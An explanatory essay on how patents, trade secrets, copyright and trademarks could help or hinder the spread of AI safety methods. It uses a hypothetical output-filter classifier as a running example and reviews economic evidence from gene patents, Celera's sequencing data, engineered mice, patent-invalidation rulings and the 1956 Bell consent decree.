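# Patents, trademarks and the spread of AI safety methods

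## What do patents and trademarks control, and how could they affect the spread of a method?

A patent is a right that a government gives an inventor to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. A trademark is a name or sign that identifies a product's source to buyers; it does not protect how the product works. Both belong to intellectual property law, together with copyright and trade secret law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Law* (2026), an overview written for the US Congress, these rights are generally meant to encourage innovation and the spread of knowledge. But they work by letting some people exclude others, which can hold back that spread.

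That tension is strong in AI safety. A method that makes AI systems less dangerous does more good when more developers use it, and much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. But if its inventor patents the method, every other developer needs permission to use it.

A safety technique is a method for making an AI system safer or for testing its safety, such as a training procedure or a way of finding harmful outputs. A safety tool is software, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that makes a technique usable. Patents can cover the technique itself, while copyright and trademarks apply to the tool. Diffusion is the spread of a technique or tool to developers other than the one that made it, and follow-on research is research or product development that builds on an earlier invention. A patent can affect one without affecting the other. For example, an owner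 might let every university study a method but charge companies so much that none of them uses it.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory called Alder builds a classifier, a small second model that checks a chatbot's answers before users see them and blocks the harmful ones. Alder distributes the software under the name Breakwater.

### How a patent works

Williams (2017) explains in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?* that a US patent application has two main parts. The specification describes the invention and cites the prior art, meaning earlier public knowledge that can prevent a later patent on the same thing. The patent claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing. Alder's first claim might cover a method of (a) splitting a draft answer into segments, (b) scoring each segment for harm with a second model and (c) withholding the answer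 once the running total passes a threshold. This claim is only an illustration, and a real examiner might well find it old or obvious.

A competitor infringes this claim if its product performs all three listed steps, even if it then adds a human reviewer. A product that scores the whole answer in a single pass falls outside the wording. Courts can also find infringement when a product falls just outside the wording but does something equivalent, so the listed steps don't set an exact boundary.

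Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Examiners usually reject an application at first. Williams describes this as an invitation to revise, and the applicant then narrows the claims and tries again. Of the new applications that inventors filed in the United States from 1996 to 2005, 55.8% led directly to a patent, and 71.2% led to one if closely related later filings are included. Williams adds that almost any application would presumably succeed if the applicant accepted narrow enough claims. The number of patents in a field is therefore a poor measure of how much they block.

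A patent holds only in the country or region that grants it, so Alder must file separately wherever it wants protection. The filings on one invention are together called a patent family. In the United States, a patent takes effect when it is granted and ends 20 years after the filing date, under the U.S. Code's section on the *Contents and term of patent*. That 20-year period is longer than large language models have existed. If the patent office takes more than three years over an application, the owner can generally have the extra days added to the end of the term. The owner must also pay fees to keep the patent in force. When Williams wrote, these were $1,600, $3,600 and $7,400, due 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after the grant.

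The patent office publishes most applications promptly after 18 months, under the U.S. Code's section on the *Confidential status of applications*. The USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* (2022) explains that an applicant who will not file abroad can ask the office not to publish. Until publication, a competitor cannot look the application up. Once Alder has its patent, it can claim a reasonable royalty for the period before the grant, back to the publication date, from a competitor who actually knew of the application, if the granted claims are substantially the same as the published ones.

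The novelty rule affects researchers who publish before filing for a patent, and it differs between the United States and Europe. US law gives inventors a one-year grace period in which their own disclosure does not count against them. If Alder presents its classifier in a paper on 1 March 2026, it has until 1 March 2027 to file in the United States. In Europe, publishing the paper before filing destroys the classifier's novelty. *Non-prejudicial disclosures*, an article of the European Patent Convention, allows only two exceptions, each lasting six months. One covers an evident abuse against the applicant, such as a leak in breach of confidence, and the other covers display at certain official international exhibitions. An ordinary machine learning conference fits neither exception. The patent attorneys Dehns add that the case law makes even the abuse exception hard to meet.

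Suppose Alder had instead filed in the United States on 1 February 2026, a month before the paper. It could have filed in Europe within a year and kept the earlier date. The US office would publish the application around August 2027, and any patent would expire in February 2046. A laboratory that publishes first and never files gives up its own chance at a patent, but its paper becomes prior art against anyone who later tries to patent the same method.

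A competitor that has never heard of Alder and develops the same three steps independently still infringes. Lemley (2007), in *Should Patent Infringement Require Proof of Copying?*, points out that no other branch of intellectual property law gives owners this power over independent developers. Cotropia and Lemley (2008), in *Copying in Patent Law*, studied how often patent defendants had copied. In a random sample of 193 US complaints, only 21 (10.9%) alleged copying. In computers and software, under 3% of cases included such an allegation.

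The absence of a copying allegation in nine complaints out of ten suggests that those defendants were independent inventors, since alleging copying helps a plaintiff who wants higher damages. It is not proof, because a plaintiff can win without mentioning copying. *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement* (Vermont, 2006) proposed excusing anyone who made the invention before learning that someone else already had. If two firms reached the same idea independently, the monopoly would become a duopoly. Such a rule would matter in AI, where several laboratories often work on the same problem at once, but it is not US law.

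Research use is also a weak defence against a claim of patent infringement. John Madey, a physicist, moved a laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke University and owned two patents that some of its equipment used. He resigned after Duke removed him as director, and he sued when Duke kept running the equipment. The trial court sided with Duke because the use was academic and non-profit. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit reversed that decision and confined the research exemption to acts done for "amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". It reasoned that teaching students and attracting grants are part of a university's legitimate business, and that non-profit status is not decisive. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply the narrower test.

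On that reading, a non-profit group that runs Alder's method to test whether attackers can defeat it has no safe harbour, because testing is its business. Patent owners have traditionally tolerated infringement by universities because suing one tends to cost more than it brings in, but an owner can still decide to sue.

### Trade secrets, copyright and trademarks

Alder could instead keep its method secret. A trade secret is information that the law protects only while its holder keeps it secret. Under the U.S. Code, the holder must take reasonable measures to do so, and the information's value must come from not being generally known. The holder doesn't have to apply for protection, and it has no fixed term. Trade secret protection is weaker than a patent in one respect, because the definition of "improper means" in the U.S. Code (2021) excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation.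 A competitor who worked out the scoring rule by studying Breakwater's behaviour would therefore not be stealing the secret. A well-kept secret can still limit diffusion more than a patent does, because no one else learns the method and the protection has no expiry date.

Copyright covers the code that Alder's engineers wrote. It begins as soon as they save the file, and they don't need to apply for it, according to the 2022 edition of the Congressional Research Service's overview. It does not cover the idea behind the code. The U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* excludes any procedure, process, system or method of operation, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Ideas, Methods, or Systems* lists formulas and algorithms among the things copyright does not protect. A competitor needs a licence to copy Alder's files into its own product (an open-source licence is one way to give everybody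 that permission), but it may read Alder's paper and write its own program that scores segments in the same way.

A trademark would protect only the word Breakwater, leaving anyone free to copy the method under another name. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a trademark identifies one maker's goods and distinguishes them from those of others. Its owner can prevent confusingly similar uses for the same kind of product, potentially forever, according to a table by Hickey and Long for the Congressional Research Service. The same table lists generic terms as ineligible, so Alder could not claim the phrase "output filter". A certification mark, which is a variant of the trademark, lets others use a name on products that meet a published standard.

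A company can combine these rights. Alder might patent the three steps, keep its training data secret, release the code and register the name. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, found that large AI developers similarly built up patents while giving away research and software. Of the four rights, only a patent stops a developer who has worked out the method independently from using it, so patents raise the most doubt about whether a method will spread.

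### How a patent could slow a method down

The simplest way a patent can slow the spread of a method is by raising its price. Suppose a developer would gain 100 from installing Alder's classifier, mostly through fewer scandals and lawsuits, and installation would cost it 80. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain 500. If the method is free, the developer comes out 20 ahead and installs it, and society is better off by 500 − 80 = 420. If Alder asks for a royalty of 30, the developer would end up with 100 − 80 − 30 = −10, so it declines. Alder collects nothing and society misses out on the 420. This loss occurs because the classifier isn't installed; the royalty itself would only move money from one firm to another.

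This result assumes that Alder either does not know the developer's margin or charges everyone the same royalty. Otherwise, it would have asked for a little under 20 and made the sale. The result also assumes that the developer counts only its own benefit of 100, that no law requires the classifier, and that no free substitute works as well. Four fifths of the benefit goes to people outside the bargain, so a small royalty can prevent a large gain. For the same reason, free licensing is not always enough. If installation cost 105, the developer would reject the method even with no royalty, and only a legal duty or a subsidy would change its decision.

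An owner may also refuse to license a patent at any price. Alder, for example, might prefer to advertise its own chatbot as the only one with Breakwater's protection. Oklahoma State University's *What are Patents, Trademarks, Servicemarks, and Copyrights?* explains that a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others but not the right to use the invention. Alder itself might therefore need a licence from someone with an earlier and broader patent. The same text notes that the owner has to enforce the patent without the patent office's help. A patent doesn't block anyone if its owner never enforces it and everyone trusts that the owner never will.

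Developers have to decide whether to use a method before they can be sure that no patent covers it. To check whether it can legally ship a filter, a firm must search for patents, read the claims and guess how a court would interpret them, while the newest applications are still confidential. US courts can raise the damages against a firm that infringed wilfully, which gives engineers some reason not to read patents at all. Many technology companies say that they hold patents only to deter lawsuits. Calvin and Leung quote a Google patent lawyer, Suzanne Michel, who in 2013 called the pattern "mutually assured destruction", and they report that Google and DeepMind described their AI patents as defensive. This deterrence works between firms that both have large portfolios. A small safety laboratory with no patents cannot threaten to countersue, so it has to trust that the larger firm will not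 sue.

Finally, patents can slow the spread of a method when too many owners hold rights to its parts. In 1998 Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg argued in the journal *Science* that biomedical research faced a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which a resource goes underused because too many people can keep others out. This is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which herds overgraze a pasture because nobody can keep others out. A company that needs a dozen patented gene fragments to develop one drug, each with a different owner, has to make a dozen deals, and any one owner can block the project. Heller and Eisenberg expected the owners to have trouble pooling their rights because bargaining is costly, universities and companies want different things, and people tend to overvalue what they own.

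Some algebra shows how far use could fall even if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a large group of developers have willingness to pay spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each adopts a method if it is worth more to them than the total royalties. The share who use it is then 1 minus its total price. The method needs the patents of *n* owners, and each sets a royalty *r* independently. If the other owners together charge *R*, one owner earns *r*(1 − *R* − *r*), which is largest when *r* = 1 − *R* − *r*. Each owner's best royalty therefore equals the share of developers who use the method. Since the owners are alike, each charges 1/(*n* + 1), the total price is *n*/(*n* + 1), and the share of developers who use the method is 1/(*n* + 1).

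| Owners | Total price | Share using the method | Combined royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/11 | 0.08 |

If the method were free, everyone would use it. Half would use it if one owner charged a royalty, and only a sixth would if five owners each charged one. The five owners would also collect less in total than a single owner, 0.14 compared with 0.25, because each ignores how its own royalty reduces the others' sales. Augustin Cournot worked out the same logic in 1838 for sellers of copper and zinc, both of which a brass maker needs.

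The arithmetic assumes that developers need every patent, that each owner charges everyone the same price and enforces it, and that the owners do not coordinate. The last assumption could easily fail, because if the five owners offered a joint licence at 1/2, use would triple and their income would nearly double. Heller and Eisenberg argue, in effect, that such deals often fail. The National Academies' *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy* (2003) examined whether they do through 70 interviews at biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms and at universities.

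### How a patent could speed it up

The traditional defence of patents begins with the claim that they encourage inventors to disclose methods they would otherwise keep secret, in exchange for the right to exclude others from using them. The evidence Williams reviews on this is thin. In Lisa Ouellette's survey of nanotechnology researchers, 64% had read patents, and 70% of those readers had used them as a source of technical information, or about 45% of all respondents. Critics reply that many patents contain little useful detail, or that inventors mainly patent what they would have disclosed anyway. The second criticism is strong wherever researchers already publish papers and code, since the patent then adds little that a reader could not find elsewhere.

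A patent can also make an idea easier to sell. A buyer cannot judge a secret method without seeing it, and has less reason to pay after seeing it. With a patent, or a published application that may become one, the inventor can show the whole method and still have something to license. Deepak Hegde and Hong Luo found signs of this in biomedicine, as Williams reports. After a US law began to require publication at 18 months, licensing after the grant became 20% less likely and licensing between publication and grant became significantly more likely, so deals seem to have moved earlier. This is evidence about the effect of publication, and does not show that there would have been fewer deals without patents.

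Patents can also reward invention, and a method that nobody develops cannot spread. If Alder's classifier cost 150 to develop and ten developers would each pay at least 15 to use it, Alder could recover its costs through royalties. If everyone may copy the classifier for free, Alder needs some other return. Such returns do exist. Calvin and Leung observe that commercial AI grew enormously while the law on patenting it remained unsettled, and they take this to suggest that the field can innovate without patents. That may be harder for safety work, because the firm that pays for it receives less of its value.

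Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, put the reward and the spread into one model. They start from a world of free imitation. A number of firms *k*₀ each pay a cost *c* at the outset to invent a way of making a new product. Everyone else, out of *N* potential producers, waits to copy, and an outsider's chance of picking up the idea rises with the number *k* of firms already using it:

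d*k*/d*t* = γ*k*(*N* − *k*)

Here γ measures how easily ideas pass from firm to firm. With 100 potential producers, the rate of spread is 99γ when one firm uses the idea, 2,500γ when 50 do, and 99γ again when 99 do. The number of users therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and levelling off at the end. The number of American carmakers grew this way, from three in 1895 to more than 200 by 1910, as did the number of personal computer makers, from two in 1975 to more than 430 by 1992. Jovanovic and Wang fit the model to these two industries and 16 others.

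In Jovanovic and Wang's model, inventors earn their money before imitators arrive and push the price down. Too few firms invest, because inventors ignore what imitators will gain. But paying inventors the full value of every copy would lead too many firms to invest, because each extra inventor leaves fewer outsiders to copy the other inventors' ideas. The best licensing rate is between zero and that full value. It varies by industry and is low for cars and computers. If a government cannot make patents work and instead slows imitation to lengthen inventors' lead, inventors gain but society as a whole is worse off.

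The model cannot produce the failure in the first worked example. Its licence fee is a share of the imitator's profit, so it cannot turn that profit into a loss, as Alder's flat royalty of 30 could. The imitators in the model are also eager to copy because copying gives them a product to sell, whereas a developer who copies a safety filter may gain very little. An S-curve in the number of carmakers is weak evidence about patents, since Jovanovic and Wang assume free imitation for these industries and do not test it. They support the assumption by citing surveys in which only about 18% of US firms that do research seek any patents, and fewer than 1.5% of granted patents are ever litigated.

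### Which predictions can evidence test?

If royalties or refusals hold a method back, its use should jump when the patent expires or the owner gives it away, and the developers who gain least from the method should be the last to adopt it. If the anticommons is real, removing a patent should matter more in fields where rights are split among many owners. Researchers can also check whether follow-on work increases after a court strikes down a patent, or compare follow-on work on inventions whose patent applications succeeded with work on similar inventions whose applications failed. Williams points out that the technical information is public on both sides of such comparisons, so any difference comes from the right to exclude and not from disclosure.

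The reward for inventing is much harder to measure. Williams attributes this to missing inventions, which were scientifically possible but which nobody brought to market. No database lists them. The 500 in the first example is nearly as hard to measure, because a study can count how many developers adopted a filter, but the harm it prevented leaves few records.

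## Do patents slow follow-on research?

Comparing research on patented and unpatented inventions can mislead, because valuable inventions attract both patents and research. Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the DNA sequences claimed in US patents to a list of 26,440 human genes. Inventors had patented about 30% of them. By 2012, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 13.6% of the patented genes and 6.2% of the others. This gap doesn't measure the effect of patents, because inventors had patented genes that already looked promising. Scientists had published more about those genes than about the others between 1970 and 1990, before the patents existed.

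Economists call this problem "selection". It can make a harmful patent look harmless, or the reverse. A convincing study therefore needs to compare similar inventions, some protected and some not, where the difference in protection arose for reasons unrelated to their value.

Follow-on research is also hard to count. Companies rarely disclose their licences, so most researchers count citations in later patents or scientific papers. Genes are an exception because a US patent application that claims a gene must list its exact sequence. This lets economists count the papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests for each gene, whether or not anyone patented it, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from biomedicine.

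### When the owner controls the data or the material

Some of the clearest losses occurred where an owner could restrict access to what scientists wanted to study. Celera, a company led by Craig Venter, began sequencing the human genome in 1999, in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project posted its sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in that draft too. For up to two years, Celera was the only source for the sequences of 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known.

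Celera applied for patents on its sequences but mostly failed to get them, probably because it could not say what the genes did. It restricted use of the data by contract instead. Anyone who agreed not to redistribute the data could view it on Celera's website or order it on a free DVD. Academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

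A contract of this kind binds only the people who accept it, so Celera could not stop the public project from sequencing the same genes independently and giving the results away. A patent can stop even an independent inventor. But the contract was more restrictive than a patent in one respect, because it kept Celera's sequences out of GenBank and the other open databases that geneticists used every day, whereas a patent application would have put them there.

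*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) compares Celera's genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in the same year. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene on its links to traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 per publicly sequenced gene. By 2009, 3.0% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the publicly sequenced genes.

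Part of that gap arose because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance, which left Celera with less promising ones. After Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the shortfall in research and product development was about 20 to 30%.

Williams then tracked the same genes over time and found that publications on a gene rose in the first year after it entered the public domain and stayed higher. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 that it sequenced in 2003. Earlier publications on a gene do not predict which group it fell into, so the extra year under contract seems to have been close to accidental. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon converged, but the genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait through the end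 of the data, as if scientists had permanently lost a year of work on them.

These figures don't show that total research fell by 20 to 30%, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead. The harm would then be that they worked on their second choice. The estimates also leave out any benefit from Celera's entry into the race. The public project aimed to finish in 2005 and moved its target to 2003 after Celera announced its plans.

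Genetically engineered mice raise a similar problem of access, but this one involves patents. In the early 1980s, Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard created the OncoMouse, which is highly susceptible to cancer. The patent office granted a broad patent on it in 1988, and DuPont, the chemical company, held the exclusive licence. DuPont demanded rights over discoveries made with the mice, known as reach-through rights, and wanted to review the scientists' publications. It also controlled patents on Cre-lox, another technique for engineering mice.

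In 1998 and 1999, according to the American Economic Association, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that relaxed these terms. Academics got a free licence without reach-through rights, and the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, made the mice available. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied citations to more than 2,000 articles, each describing a new mouse. About a tenth of the articles described mice covered by the agreements, and the rest described mice produced in other ways.

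They compared the change in citations between the two groups. Suppose yearly citations to an average DuPont mouse rose from 10 to 15, while those to an average mouse in the other group rose from 10 to 12. The agreements would then have raised citations to the DuPont mouse by 25%, from 12 to 15. The actual increase was between 20 and 40%, according to Williams, who cites an earlier draft of the study.

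Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the same mouse before, and their papers took the research in new directions. The type of restriction also mattered. Cre-lox mice had been hard to obtain, and opening access to them led to more basic research. Scientists could already get OncoMice but needed separate licences as they moved towards applications, and for these mice the growth was in applied research. The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), found that greater openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is some evidence against the fear that weaker rights discourage invention, at least in academic science.

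But the agreements changed the price, the legal terms and the supply of mice at the same time. We therefore cannot tell from the comparison how much of the increase a free patent licence alone would have produced if the mice had still been hard to get.

### When researchers can already read the invention

Gene patents make it possible to test the effect of the legal right alone. The US patent office publishes most unsuccessful applications filed on or after 29 November 2000, as well as successful ones, so Sampat and Williams could compare patented and unpatented genes that had been equally disclosed to scientists.

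The study compared 4,858 genes in successful patent applications with 10,666 that appeared only in unsuccessful ones. Before 2001, the two groups had similar numbers of papers and clinical trials, which suggests that the patent office was not simply picking the more valuable genes. The numbers stayed similar afterwards. In the main analysis, the 95% confidence intervals (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) excluded a change of more than 2% in either direction for papers and trials. Across all measures of follow-on work, the intervals tended to exclude changes larger than 5 to 15%. On average, 12% of genes had a diagnostic test, and the share was 0.9 percentage points lower for patented genes.

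Examiners might still have approved applications that were better in some way the data do not record. To address this, Sampat and Williams used the fact that applicants cannot choose their examiners. A central office classifies each application and sends it to one of about 300 specialist groups, where a supervisor assigns it to an examiner. Some groups assign applications by the last digit of the application number, and others give the oldest application in the queue to an examiner who asks for work. Neither rule depends on the quality of the invention.

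Some examiners grant patents much more readily than others. Sampat and Williams measured each examiner's leniency with a separate set of about 14,000 applications on non-human DNA. They compared the examiner's grant rate with the rates of colleagues in the same group and year. An application that went to an examiner whose grant rate was 10 percentage points higher was 8.8 percentage points more likely to be granted.

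The last step is to compare later research on genes that went to lenient and strict examiners. Suppose that genes whose examiners were 10 points more lenient attracted 0.88% fewer papers. Those examiners would have granted 8.8 more patents per 100 applications. If leniency affects research only by producing patents, each patent must have reduced papers on its gene by 0.88 ÷ 0.088 = 10%. This is called the instrumental variable method, and the examiner's leniency is the instrument.

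The estimates excluded falls of more than 9% in papers and trials on the main measure. They were much less precise for diagnostic tests, where they could not exclude a fall of up to 42%. The estimates would also be biased if lenient examiners differed in other ways that affect follow-on research, for example by granting broader patents or deciding faster. Sampat and Williams could not rule this out, but they found that applications with signs of higher value, such as filings in more countries, were no more likely to go to lenient examiners.

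Gene patents may still have hindered some companies, despite the finding of no important average effect. Patent owners ran only 0.1% of the clinical trials on their genes, so other companies must have obtained licences, found ways around the patents or not needed permission. The drug company Bristol Myers reportedly abandoned research on more than 50 cancer-related proteins because of conflicts with gene patent owners. It then licensed a method from another firm, Athersys, for using such proteins without infringing.

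The results also cover only applications from late 2000 to 2005. Heller and Eisenberg's warning about too many owners was partly about earlier patents on gene fragments.

A patent on published work can still have some effect on follow-on research. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, examined 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* from 1997 to 1999. For 169 of them, the patent office later granted a US patent on the same discovery, on average about three years after publication. Other scientists could therefore build on each of these discoveries both before and after the patent took effect.

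After the grant, citations to the article fell by 9 to 17% relative to the trend for similar articles. The decline grew with time and was stronger when the authors worked in the public sector. This is a modest effect from a single journal, and citations are a loose measure of use. The effect may also be compatible with the gene results. A scientist who switches from a patented technique to another stops citing the article on the first technique, which counts as a loss in Murray and Stern's data. If the scientist keeps studying the same gene, Sampat and Williams would count no loss.

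### When owners and users fail to agree

If a follow-on project is worth more than it costs, the patent owner and the researcher could both gain from a licence. In the small model in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015), the two may still fail to agree because only the researcher knows what the project is worth.

Suppose a follow-on product costs 60 to develop and will be worth either 100 or 70. The developer can afford a licence fee of up to 40 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it will always accept a fee of 10 but will accept 40 only if the product is worth 100. Let α be the patent owner's estimate of the chance that the product is worth 100. Asking for 40 earns the owner 40α on average, which is more than 10 if α is above 1/4. In that case the owner asks for 40, and a product worth 70 is never developed, even though it would be worth more than it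 costs to develop.

Without the original patent, nobody needs a licence, but developers may get in each other's way. Suppose two firms could make the product and only one can win the patent on it. If both try, each has an even chance of a prize worth at most 100, so each expects no more than 50 in return for spending 60. Each firm therefore invests only some of the time. If a firm's rival invests with probability *p*, the firm is indifferent between investing and holding back when

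value × (1 − *p*/2) = 60

This gives *p* = 0.8 for the product worth 100 and about 0.29 for the one worth 70. The product fails to appear only if both firms hold back, so its chance of appearing is 1 − 0.2² = 96% in the first case and 1 − 0.71² = 49% in the second.

| Chance that the product is worth 100 | Product appears, with patent | Product appears, without patent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 58% |
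| 50% | 50% | 72% |
| 95% | 95% | 94% |

In the top row, the patent helps because the owner charges the low fee and licenses only one firm, which no longer fears a rival. Edmund Kitch made a similar but more general argument for patents in 1977. In the middle row, the patent blocks some worthwhile work because the owner is too unsure of the product's value to set the right fee. So we cannot tell from theory alone whether patents slow follow-on research.

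To test whether patents slow follow-on research, Galasso and Schankerman studied 1,357 decisions from 1983 to 2008 in which the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, ruled on a patent's validity. The court struck down at least one claim in 39% of them. Inventors must still cite a relevant patent after a court has struck it down, so citations from other owners' patents in the five years after the decision can measure follow-on work for both the patents that lost claims and those that didn't.

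A simple comparison shows no significant difference in follow-on research between upheld and invalidated patents. But an owner whose technology is becoming more important will spend more on defending the patent. The upheld patents may therefore be the ones that others most wanted to build on, which would hide any blocking effect.

Galasso and Schankerman got around this much as Sampat and Williams did with examiners. A computer program randomly assigns three judges to each appeal, and the majority decides. Individual judges voted against patents at rates ranging from 24% to 76%, so some patents face a tougher panel by chance. If three judges vote against patents in 30%, 40% and 50% of their other cases, and they vote independently, the chance that at least two of them will vote against a patent is 35%. For judges with rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, it is 50%.

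With this method, striking down a patent raised citations to it by about 50%. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95% range from roughly 3% to 120%. Citations did not rise significantly in the first two years, which suggests that new developers needed time to build on the invention. This delay makes the result more believable, because publicity from the ruling should have raised citations sooner. Striking down a patent more than 15 years after its filing date, when it had little time left to block anyone, had no detectable effect.

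The effect varied widely by field. Galasso and Schankerman estimate that citations rose by 178% in computers and communications, 203% in electronics and 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology. They found no significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. Patents blocked more follow-on work in fields where products combine many patentable parts and where ownership is spread among many firms, as the anticommons argument predicts. For medical instruments and drugs, they also measured follow-on work using requests for regulatory approval and clinical trials instead of patent citations, and found the same contrast between the two fields.

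The computing figure matters most for AI, but it is indirect. Galasso and Schankerman estimated how the effect varies with a field's complexity and the concentration of its ownership, then used those two features to calculate the figure for computing. When they analysed computing cases alone, the estimate was even larger but very imprecise. The same exercise for electronics gave a negative estimate that could easily be zero. So the evidence that patents block follow-on work in complex fields as a group is stronger than the evidence for any exact figure in computing.

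The clearest response came from small firms building on the patents of large ones. When an owner with more than 102 recent patents lost one in court, citations to it from firms with fewer than about five patents rose by around 520%, mostly because more small firms cited it. The estimates for medium-sized and large followers were also positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The small firms, like a small safety laboratory, have few patents to trade or to use in a countersuit.

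Of about 1.8 million US patents granted from 1980 to 1999, only 877 reached a Federal Circuit decision on validity. These patents are unusually valuable and probably offer more room for follow-on work, so Galasso and Schankerman expect their average effect to be larger than for patents in general. Even among these patents, most showed no significant effect. Patent citations also miss follow-on research that nobody patents, so the main analysis would not include a laboratory that improved on a safety method and only published a paper.

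### Why the results differ

Gene patents may have been fairly harmless partly because their owners were small, which could explain some of the contrast between the gene and court studies. Four companies accounted for 88% of the gene patent applications in Sampat and Williams's sample, and Sampat and Williams class all four as small biotechnology firms. Galasso and Schankerman found no significant blocking by small or medium-sized owners across all fields combined.

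The field of technology does not clearly explain why the results differ. Galasso and Schankerman's largest effect is for a group that combines biotechnology with medical instruments, while Sampat and Williams found almost no effect in a part of biotechnology. Sampat and Williams read the court evidence as showing no effect in the category that includes most of the gene patents they studied. The two studies define their fields differently, and it is not clear how well they agree.

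Access to data and materials is a more convincing explanation. The sequences in gene patents were in open databases, so a scientist could study a patented gene without asking its owner. Before 2003, a scientist had to accept a contract to study a Celera gene. One researcher told Williams they were unsure whether the contract allowed sharing the data with graduate students. Scientists who used DuPont's mice needed to obtain a mouse as well as a licence.

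John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen reached a similar conclusion in surveys of academic biomedical researchers, published in 2005 and 2007. They found that scientists often ignored patents and went ahead with their research. But scientists could not ignore a refusal to hand over materials. Williams reports that restricted access to research inputs, including data and software, seemed to change which projects they chose.

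Patents may affect companies more than universities, partly because owners have traditionally tolerated infringement by universities, while a small firm that plans to sell a product has more to lose from a lawsuit. A patent on a published AI safety method would therefore probably deter a start-up from selling an improved version more than it would deter academics from studying the method. If the work also requires private test data or access to a model, the owner can withhold these even without a patent.

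These studies don't show what would happen if inventors could not get patents. As Williams notes, the inventions in the gene patent and court studies were public whether or not a patent was in force, but an inventor who expected no patent might have kept the invention secret. Celera turned to its restrictive contracts after its patent applications largely failed, and Sampat and Williams suggest that both the company and society might have been better off if the patent office had granted the patents.

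Court rulings that narrow what inventors can patent may also encourage companies to keep their methods secret. In 2012, the US Supreme Court rejected patents on a method of using a diagnostic test to set drug doses. The law firm Goodwin Procter responded by advising diagnostics companies to reconsider trade secrets. In 2013, the Court struck down Myriad Genetics' claims on natural DNA from genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, partly because it feared that the claims would inhibit future innovation.

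## Do patents slow the transfer of technology between firms?

Patents probably deter companies more than academics. To measure the effect on companies, economists have looked for events that suddenly changed the terms on which firms could use an existing technology. The most useful ones happened in the United States in the twentieth century, when the government or the owner opened whole groups of patents to other firms. Economists again mostly count later patents, so they miss firms that used the technology in a product but patented nothing themselves.

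### Bell's patents after 1956

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, ran most of the US telephone network in the 1950s. The system's telephone companies bought all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment. The research subsidiary, Bell Labs, also held many patents outside telecommunications, partly because of its military work in the Second World War.

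In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. It accused Bell of shutting out competitors through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Bell kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license its existing patents free of charge. The free licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6% of the sales price, with lower rates for companies that licensed their own patents in return.

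Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared 4,533 of these patents with 70,180 patents that Bell did not own. They matched each Bell patent to others from the same year and technical field that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally often. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the estimated 0.115 without the decree.

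The increase began in 1955, a year before the decree, but companies could have anticipated the decree because Bell had offered to accept compulsory licensing in mid-1954. Citations by General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT are a better check than the timing. These four companies already shared patents with Bell and gained nothing from the decree, and their citations to Bell's patents did not rise. If Bell's fields had simply become more popular in 1955, those citations should have risen too.

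After the decree, young, small firms and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else, and accounted for about 70% of the total increase. Bell had previously preferred to exchange licences, and firms with few patents had little to offer in return. Galasso and Schankerman's court study also found the clearest response among small firms building on a large owner's patents. Bell's former employees and their co-inventors did not cite its patents more after the decree, perhaps because they already had better access.

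Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, even though 42% of Bell's patents were in that field and the lawsuit was about it. A manufacturer could now copy Bell's telephone designs for free but had almost no buyers. Bell's telephone companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. One witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market for the product.

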